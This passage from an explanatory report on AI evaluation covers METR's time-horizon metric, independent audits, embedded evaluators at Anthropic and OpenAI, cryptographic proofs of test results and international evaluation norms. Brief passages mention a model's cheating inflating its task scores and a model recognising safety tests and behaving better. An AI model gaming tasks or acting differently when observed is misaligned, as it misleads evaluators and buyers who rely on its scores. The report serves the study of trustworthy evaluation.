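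The method works best when the tests all measure one ability. Safety tests probably don't, since a single ability fitted the results poorly in the study of eight safety benchmarks described earlier. Researchers can link two tests of refusing harmful requests with some confidence. But a single "safety" scale used year after year would mix several abilities, and scores could rise simply because newer tests put more weight on whichever ability had improved.

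### Measuring in human time

A metric may stay useful for longer if its unit comes from outside the test. METR's time horizon, for example, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. METR times people on a range of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

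| Time a skilled person needs | Model's success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

This model has a time horizon of four hours, meaning it has even odds of completing tasks of that length. The length describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them in minutes. An employer who needs it to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to about 42 minutes, if the same curve holds.

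METR can add longer tasks when the existing ones become too easy, and its unit, the hour, keeps the same meaning. AISI has used a similar unit to measure how much models can work out without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网 reported that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

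Human completion time is a less reliable unit than it looks, because it depends on who does the task. A programmer who wrote the software may fix it in one hour when a newcomer would need five. Timing people also becomes more expensive as models improve, because testing better models requires longer tasks. To time three engineers on a single task that takes four weeks of full-time work, an evaluator must pay for about 480 hours of skilled labour.

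Cheating is a more immediate difficulty, and using a unit from outside the test does not stop it from distorting the result. METR began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on the current version of its tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. In the example above, suppose cheating would raise the success rate to 75% on four-hour tasks and 50% on 16-hour tasks. The horizon is four hours if METR counts runs with cheating as failures and 16 hours if it counts them as successes.

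The natural unit for measuring fairness in hiring is the number of qualified women who miss a shortlist. That unit will mean the same in ten years, but the sample of applications the company uses to estimate the gap becomes outdated.

### What should endure

As models improve, evaluators should keep the definition of the construct fixed. The test procedure has to change, because questions lose their value over time and models learn to recognise familiar set-ups. A benchmark score can stay at 95% every year while contamination accounts for more and more of it, so a company that keeps its old series will be publishing a number whose meaning has drifted. If the hiring company continues to define fairness as equal chances for qualified women and qualified men, it can replace the applications, the panel that marks them and the software that runs the test, and still measure the same thing. A change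 to the definition, such as adding disability, should lead to a new claim under a new name.

Even when a metric's definition stays fixed, results from an old test and a new one can't be compared directly unless the same model has been run on both. Suppose version 3.2 had a gap of one point on the original applications. A year later, the company collects new applications and runs both versions on them, finding a gap of two points for version 4 and four points for version 3.2. Version 4 is an improvement, even though its gap is larger than the one first measured for version 3.2. The applicants have changed, perhaps because more of them now use AI to write their applications. The company also has to tell employers who still use version 3.2 to choose whom to interview that it no longer keeps the two-point promise.

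## Independent checking and what it can establish

The hiring company wants its shortlisting gap to be small, so buyers have reason to doubt the figure it reports, even if the metric is sound and the test is new. The fifth premise is that someone independent can check the result. How much they can establish depends on the kind of check, what the company lets them see, and whether they can report an unfavourable result without harming themselves.

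### Four kinds of check

An outsider could repeat the company's test, run a different one, audit how the company tests its products, or certify that the product meets stated criteria.

| Check | Access needed | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | The same version of the software, the 24,000 applications, the settings and the scoring code | The company reported its own result accurately |
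| Running a new test | The software, plus applications that the auditor has collected and had marked | The gap is also small on data the company did not choose |
| Auditing the process | Internal records and interviews with staff | The company tests each release as it claims to, and acts on the results |
| Certifying the result | Published criteria, evidence from the other checks, and notice of later changes | Version 3.2 met those criteria on a given date |

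The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described in a 2025 report how its members use outside assessors. Assessors who repeat tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They sometimes find coding errors or discover that slightly rewording a prompt changes the score. They need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and both are often hard to get.

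Repeating part of a test can be enough to catch a false result. To make its gap look one point smaller, the hiring company would have to record 120 of its 12,000 qualified women as shortlisted when the software had rejected them. That is 0.5% of the 24,000 records. If an auditor reruns the software on 600 applications chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 0.95

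The auditor has to choose the 600. If the company chooses them, it can leave out the false records.

Even a complete rerun would not reveal that the recruiters who marked the applications had underrated women, but a new test with a different panel might. If the auditor's test shows a gap of three points and the company's shows one, though, either panel could be at fault, and the two sides may argue for months. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that outside assessors' methods vary in quality, and that few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity.

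Audits of a company's process and reasoning can rely mostly on documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was too small, with questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall level of risk. The review did not show that the risk was high. A review like this can establish that an argument is weak, but it cannot find faults that appear only when someone runs the software.

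A certificate is valuable because a named organisation has compared the evidence with public criteria and will lose credibility if it was careless. The certificate itself adds no evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to treat their findings as evidence and let regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide how to act on them. The certificate would also lapse when the product changed enough to fall outside the evaluation boundary.

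### Graded levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. The paper covers audits that use confidential information to verify safety and security claims made by frontier developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the most advanced.

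| Level | What auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assess particular systems | The best practice as of January 2026; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
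| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure confidence in an audit, not the safety of a company. An AAL-2 audit might find serious problems, and a company that passed an AAL-1 audit might be safer than one that passed at AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond released products because an unreleased model can be stolen, or can cause harm when its developer uses it internally. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when one of those assumptions stops holding.

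Auditors cannot yet rule out determined deception by a company. If an auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 finds nothing wrong, the company's account is consistent with everything the auditor saw, but the company may have withheld a document that would have changed the conclusion. This matters less for the hiring software, which an auditor can test on newly collected applications, than for a claim about how a company trains its models.

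### Conditions for independence

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. The evaluators are therefore asking the public to judge them by a standard they wrote themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the non-profit evaluator founded the Forum and chairs it.

Two of the conditions in AEF-1 directly concern independence. The company that provides the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator and any project staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

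In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) considers these conditions far too weak. He points out that the question about staff is in the present tense, so someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites METR's disclosures for a recent assessment of Anthropic. METR disclosed that one evaluator had been discussing a job there, yet the answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was still no.

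Bak-Coleman also objects that the rule on control covers only the company under evaluation. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a minority investor may have no influence over its assessments. But buyers would reasonably want a rule for cases where a competitor does control the assessor.

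*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the broader criticism that many of the Forum's 12 members share staff, board members and wealthy donors with one another and with the AI industry. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators often know the developers they evaluate and agree with them about which risks matter, so an honest evaluator may overlook the same things as the developer.

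Brundage and colleagues would require waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Waiting periods would do more than disclosure to address the conflict of interest created by a possible job offer. They would also shrink an already small pool of experts, since many people who know how to test advanced models learned at the companies that build them.

In September 2026, several AI companies said they would admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The Forum responded with an open letter, which more than 100 people initially signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

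- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to talk freely to the company's board.
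- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they reach them.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable work, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories ask for more than AEF-1 does on editorial control and business ties, but their letter binds nobody.

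### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI systems that pursue hidden aims.

| Term | Open letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
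|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior employees doing comparable work | Six METR staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Control of publication | Evaluators have full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
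| Delay | The redaction process must have a time limit | METR published a week after its work ended | OpenAI can request delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the practical arrangements, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms on who publishes are both close to what the letter demands. OpenAI's term on access is hard to judge without knowing each agreed scope, which could be as wide as the letter demands or much narrower. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the variety of evaluators, with four organisations under similar terms. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

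Evaluators' payment arrangements vary. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for its November report but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Nobody has disclosed a payment that depends on a favourable result, but a firm investing $1 billion has a strong reason to keep its client.

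METR's access has improved quickly. For METR's (2026) September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. For the November report, METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and use of AI.

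This access changed what METR could conclude. In August, Anthropic had publicly written that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of that report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for saying.

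However, the public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if Anthropic had also controlled how the gaps were described.

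Bak-Coleman warns that an evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften its conclusions, even if it works for free. No rule on redaction or payment can remove this threat. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument in May and had better access by August, which is some evidence against the concern. But this is one evaluator and one company, at a time when Anthropic was under pressure to show that it welcomed scrutiny.

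### Access, evidence and confidentiality

The Brookings article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. An evaluator with access may still have no sound method for answering the question that matters. After 11 weeks of access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Some of this uncertainty would remain even if METR had seen all of the company's files, because nobody has a settled way to measure the pace of AI research.

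Buyers also learn nothing from an auditor's access alone. Suppose the hiring company announces that an auditor spent three months in its offices. The gap could still be one point or ten. Buyers need to know which claim the auditor checked, how the auditor checked it, and what the auditor could not see.

Developers argue that they cannot publish everything. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and protecting training data and model weights in particular. It warns that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help people get around them. Some assessors also want models with fewer safeguards, to test their underlying capabilities, and the Forum warns that a leak of such a model could be dangerous. It adds that repeating a test exactly may reveal trade secrets or require infrastructure that a company cannot safely share. Anthropic's *An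 update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives confidentiality as the reason for employing evaluators, who can examine what the public can't and then publish their reasoned conclusions.

This is a good argument for restricting what evaluators publish and for making them prove they can keep a secret, but a weaker one for restricting what they see. The developer usually decides the minimum evaluators need to see, and they cannot ask for a document they don't know exists. A developer might honestly judge a file irrelevant when an evaluator would have found a serious problem in it.

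Kalkar and colleagues propose binding arbitration for these disputes. An evaluator would record each request for information and the reason for it. The company could object and offer an alternative, such as a summary, and a neutral arbitrator would decide. If the company still did not provide the information, the evaluator could report that it had insufficient evidence. Companies would then gain little by withholding files, because they would not want to show customers that result.

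Sometimes the company being examined does not have the information. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside contractor for data from its automated system, and failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data. The hiring company could have the same trouble with the firm that supplies its language model. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share such information directly with evaluators.

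"From responsible AI principles to verifiable practice" also proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report. An employer that uses the hiring software would learn how it performs in that setting, without seeing the supplier's trade secrets. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. This is a better compromise than a single redacted report, because someone outside the company could at least check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

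### Who could pay

An evaluator's dependence on its client is an old problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger when AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

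Kalkar and colleagues draw on several arrangements from other fields.

| Existing model | Who pays | Weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors | Companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | Pays for supervising auditors; companies still hire their own |
| "Skilled person" reviews for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
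| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million | Depends on Meta to top up the trust |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Brands that have signed, on a sliding scale | Brands can decline to sign |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers jointly | Needs public money and separate committees to keep funders away from reviews |

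They propose a compulsory fund based on these. Companies would pay in according to how much evaluation their products needed. A separate administrator would choose a qualified IVO for each job, and a company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. The fund would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the money would go towards repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this.

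Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, makes a similar proposal for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees and assign auditors to companies. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer to have the government supervise private auditors rather than do all the testing itself, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies. Their scheme is opt-in, unlike the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

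A voluntary scheme is politically easier and could start sooner, but a company that expects a bad result can stay out or keep choosing its own auditor. A compulsory fund avoids this problem but needs legislation. In the United States, legislation has so far gone further in licensing or studying IVOs than in funding them. Either scheme would depend heavily on its administrator. An administrator that favoured familiar firms, or assigned a cybersecurity specialist to test hiring software, would produce weak audits even though the companies being audited had not chosen their auditors.

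Philanthropy is the other main source of money. It frees evaluators from relying on clients for income, but donors may have stakes in AI companies or strong views about which risks deserve attention. An evaluator funded to study catastrophes may never examine how AI affects job applicants. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

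### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of the trust that an audit requires. They let a company prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the model. For the hiring software, the procedure would have four steps.

1. **Commit to the model and the test.** The company puts the file containing version 3.2 through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file almost certainly produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The company publishes the hash. An independent examiner does the same for the test applications, the settings and the scoring code, adding some random data so that nobody can confirm a guess about their contents. Neither side can now change its files without others being able to detect it.

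2. **Run the test.** In one method, both sides send their encrypted files to a secure area of a chip, often called a trusted execution environment. The chip is designed to keep the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. It checks the files against the published hashes, runs the software on the applications and calculates the gap.

3. **Attest to the result.** The chip signs a statement containing the hashes, the code it ran and the score, using a key that its manufacturer built into it. This is the remote attestation described earlier, with a test result attached.

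4. **Check the statement.** Anyone can verify the signature and compare the hashes with those published at the start.

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the secure chip in the second and third steps. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result, and others can check it without seeing the private inputs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues used such proofs to show that models with secret weights had reached stated scores for performance or fairness on public data. They demonstrated this on several real models.

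The main obstacle is that producing a proof can take thousands of times as much computation as running the model. If each application took 15 minutes to prove, the company's 24,000 applications would keep one machine busy for 250 days. Each proof would be quick to check. Developers also usually have to round the numbers in a model before they can produce a proof, so they must make sure the rounded version behaves like the one they sell.

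Secure hardware requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip runs the model almost as usual. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) presents a system for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other, and tests a prototype by running typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The developer keeps its weights secret and the auditor keeps its questions secret, which also helps prevent contamination. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, however, this approach depends on the chip being secure. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from hardware of this kind.

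Neither method stops a company from picking its best result. Suppose the software's true gap is five points, and the company tests it on 500 qualified women and 500 qualified men. The measured gap will be two points or less by chance about 11% of the time. If the company tries ten such test sets, it has about a 70% chance of getting at least one result that low, and it can publish a genuine proof of that result. To prevent this, the examiner has to fix the test set in advance and keep a public record of every run.

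The proof also depends on what the parties put into it. A hash confirms that nobody changed the test applications after the examiner committed to them, but it can't show that the recruiters marked them fairly. If a model recognises that it is undergoing a safety test and behaves better as a result, its score will be authentic but misleading.

These methods could be more useful for some of the evidence that companies now redact. Suppose METR and a developer agreed on a program to calculate how much faster the developer's research had become. A secure chip could run the program on confidential records, and METR could publish the signed result without revealing them. Readers would know that the figure came from that program and those records. They would still need METR's staff to check whether the records were complete and whether the program measured the right thing.

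## How far institutions already agree on evaluation norms

An auditor can confirm the hiring company's shortlisting gap, but others may not accept the auditor's methods. If every regulator and customer wants a different test, the company has to be evaluated again for each one. The sixth premise is that institutions can agree closely enough on how to evaluate AI to use one another's results.

People who report a consensus on AI evaluation may mean any of four things, which the hiring example can separate.

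| Kind of agreement | What vendors, auditors and regulators would accept |
|---|---|
| Values | The software should treat applicants fairly |
| Procedure | Vendors test every release on applications that an outside panel has marked, and publish the settings |
| Metrics | Vendors report the difference between the shortlisting rates of qualified women and qualified men |
| Thresholds | The difference must not exceed two percentage points |

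Anyone can accept one row and reject the next. A regulator must accept the second and third rows to use another institution's results, but not always the fourth. For example, a country with a one-point limit can use a gap that another country measured, but not that country's verdict that the product passed.

### Values and the promise to evaluate

The AI principles that companies and governments have published since 2016 show wide agreement on values, at least in their wording. Countries that regulate AI very differently also increasingly accept that there is an evaluation gap to close, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

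The most prominent recent statement of this kind is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (full text published by the Dutch government, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

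The signatories made three promises about evaluation:

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. It will focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on loss of control.
- They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests.
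- They will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation.

The developers' own commitment is weaker than the third promise suggests. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already admits evaluators on its own terms could keep this commitment without changing those terms.

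Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. The declaration is good evidence that the 18 signatories share an aim, but they have mostly promised to agree on procedure later. They set no metric, threshold or deadline and did not mention fairness, so a vendor of hiring software would find little in the text to test its product against.

### What experts endorsed in 2023

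Three years earlier, experts already broadly agreed that developers should have their models evaluated. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices, and 51 people replied. The questions were about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

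In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported that 98% of respondents agreed that AI companies should test models for dangerous capabilities, and the same share supported third-party audits before release. A majority backed 49 of the survey's 50 proposed practices. On average, 85.2% agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2%, on the proposal that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing one.

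Respondents from the companies agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. But these employees' answers do not commit their employers. The researchers found no significant difference between the sectors on any single practice, which is weak evidence that the sectors agree, because a survey of 51 people can detect only large differences between groups.

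GovAI chose whom to invite to the survey, and one reviewer in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* said the sample might be biased. The reviewers also distinguished agreeing with a practice in the abstract from putting it into effect. This distinction matters because, given the survey's wording, someone who thinks an audit means two days of reading documents and someone who thinks it means 11 weeks inside the company could both strongly agree that companies should commission audits. The survey therefore shows agreement only that certain kinds of check should take place.

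### The 2026 Delphi study

A project called Evals-Consensus tried to get experts to agree on more specific practices. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a list of proposals, see how the group answered, and then rate the proposals again. This way they can change their minds without having to openly disagree with a senior colleague in a meeting.

*2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reported that the project began in early 2026 with a pre-registered protocol. The organisers recorded their method in advance, which makes it harder to change after seeing the answers. They sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and anyone interested could volunteer.

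The meaning of a consensus finding depends heavily on the rule used to define consensus. If 90 of 120 participants (75%) support a practice, it reaches consensus under a 70% rule but not under an 80% rule. A total can also hide a split between groups. If all 16 members of one group oppose a practice that everyone else supports, 87% of the 120 participants still favour it. The split would matter a great deal if those 16 were the developers who had to carry out the practice.

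Showing participants the group's answers also has a drawback, because some may move towards the majority to avoid standing out rather than because its view persuades them. Volunteers also probably care more about evaluation than the average engineer or official, so their agreement is better evidence about people who work on evaluation than about the institutions that employ them.

In June 2026, after the Delphi process and a public consultation, the project published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations and report their results. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reported that individuals and organisations from several sectors and around the world had signed an accompanying public statement. The statement goes further than the GovAI survey because its signatories publicly endorsed recommendations rather than rating proposals in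 a questionnaire.

### Norms that people endorse and norms they follow

Institutions may also show agreement in what they do. Reuel and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with Evals-Consensus, collected 730 recommendations on evaluation practice from 52 papers and sorted them into five stages, from designing an evaluation to publishing it. They built a reporting scheme from the recommendations likely to be evident in published documents and applied it to 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the scheme's fields.

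That figure probably understates what benchmark designers know and have written down, since the researchers relied on automated extraction from public sources. The researchers also did not intend every field to be compulsory. Still, a gap this large suggests that ordinary practice falls far short of the published advice on documentation.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Nine of the papers had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk, and four reported worst-case results or the results of deliberate attacks. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim.

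Researchers in this field therefore seem to share a working norm of admitting a paper's limitations, but not one of having someone else check its central claim. The pilot was tiny, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for independent verification reached only 27.8%, so the practice is unlikely to be common among papers of this kind.

### The international network

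The most detailed agreement between governments comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the joint tests described earlier. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it as they refocused on the science of evaluation. Only four members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed the Paris Declaration, but its signatories recognised the network's role in making results more comparable.

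In late 2025 the members met researchers and companies in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agree:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should report their methods, choices and reasons so that others can repeat the work.
- They should adapt prompts and settings to their purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
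- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should strengthen validity, including by estimating uncertainty and testing under realistic conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

All eight concern procedure. An evaluator could follow them all and still choose almost any metric, and the members did not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable.

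The discussions also produced five open questions. After the network's next meeting on best practice, in Seoul, AISI reported that members had published proposals on three of them by July 2026.

| Open question | What participants accepted or observed | Proposal from a member |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm? | This can tie tests to concrete scenarios, but not every evaluation measures risk | None listed |
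| What should evaluators do first? | Money, people and time are limited, so they must prioritise | France: start with the decision that the result will inform, and run cheap tests first |
| What should they disclose? | Openness about methods may help others reproduce dangerous capabilities | Canada: disclose as much as possible, but withhold details such as hazardous datasets |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Templates could be useful | None listed |
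| How should they test whole AI systems and not just models? | They should test systems | Singapore: build realistic test environments and measure how a system reaches an outcome as well as the outcome |

In several rows, the participants agreed on what evaluators should do but not on how to do it. The proposals come from individual institutes and do not yet represent a common position for the network, though they may help it reach one. The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives a fairly concrete test for disclosure, under which evaluators should share enough for others to interpret the results, judge the evaluation's quality and limits, decide about deployment and, where feasible, repeat the work.

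### What the network's guidance covers

The network completed its first best practice document in July 2026. Its members wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers with software. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, Australia contributed through its AI safety institute, and the guidance draws on network members' experience.

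The document goes beyond the eight points. Besides its rule that scoring should stay constant across models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the construct precisely, state which parts of it they exclude, and measure its components separately. It also advises them to inspect test questions by hand where possible, and to consider whether the benchmark is too easy or too hard to separate the models they want to compare. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. In the hiring example, software can easily count shortlisted women, but it may struggle to judge whether a rejection letter is respectful.

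The members leave the choice of metrics to the evaluator. In one of their examples, a hiring application, a business might favour recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision, to filter out unqualified ones. Two evaluators could therefore both follow the guidance and rank the same two products in opposite orders.

The members deliberately left out a great deal:

- tests of agents
- red teaming and other tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests
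- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
- human uplift studies, which measure whether AI makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search
- an emerging approach called open-world evaluation
- how to build a new evaluation
- how to interpret the results

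The remaining tests mostly measure what a model can do. A developer who claims that a model refuses to help build weapons, or that an agent stays within its assigned task, needs one of the excluded tests. The hiring company also falls outside the scope, because it built its own test from old applications. Even if it had used an existing test, the guidance would not help a buyer decide whether a one-point gap means the product is fair.

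The members began with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, so these exclusions do not show that the members disagree. Many of the practices also apply to agents, and the document refers evaluators to other guidance, including a protocol from METR, for the additional difficulties that agents pose. But the document is not yet evidence of international agreement on how to test agents, safeguards or tendencies.

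### Metrics and thresholds

Institutions have much less in common when it comes to metrics, and sometimes the same word refers to different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares four organisations' use of "uplift":

- Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used it for any improvement in people's performance from access to AI.
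- The British institute used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks.
- Anthropic had a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not define a method.
- OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, meant a change in performance from one version of a model to another.

Suppose people complete 20% of a set of harmless laboratory tasks without AI and 28% with a new model, and the model itself scores 15 points higher than its predecessor on a laboratory test. The uplift is eight percentage points in RAND's sense and 15 points in OpenAI's. In the British sense, the study has not measured uplift because the tasks were harmless. An official who collected these results in one spreadsheet would therefore be combining three different things under the same name. This comparison draws on documents from 2024 and 2025, so some of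 the organisations may have changed their usage since.

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own association. Its *Issue Brief*, an early guide to safety evaluations, acknowledged that researchers had little scientific consensus on how to evaluate particular safety concerns.

Some metrics become common by custom. Competing developers routinely reported the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that their models solved, although no treaty or standard required it. They shared this metric but not a procedure for measuring it, and their tools, number of trials and number of tasks differed. Agreement does not always progress from values to procedure and then to metrics.

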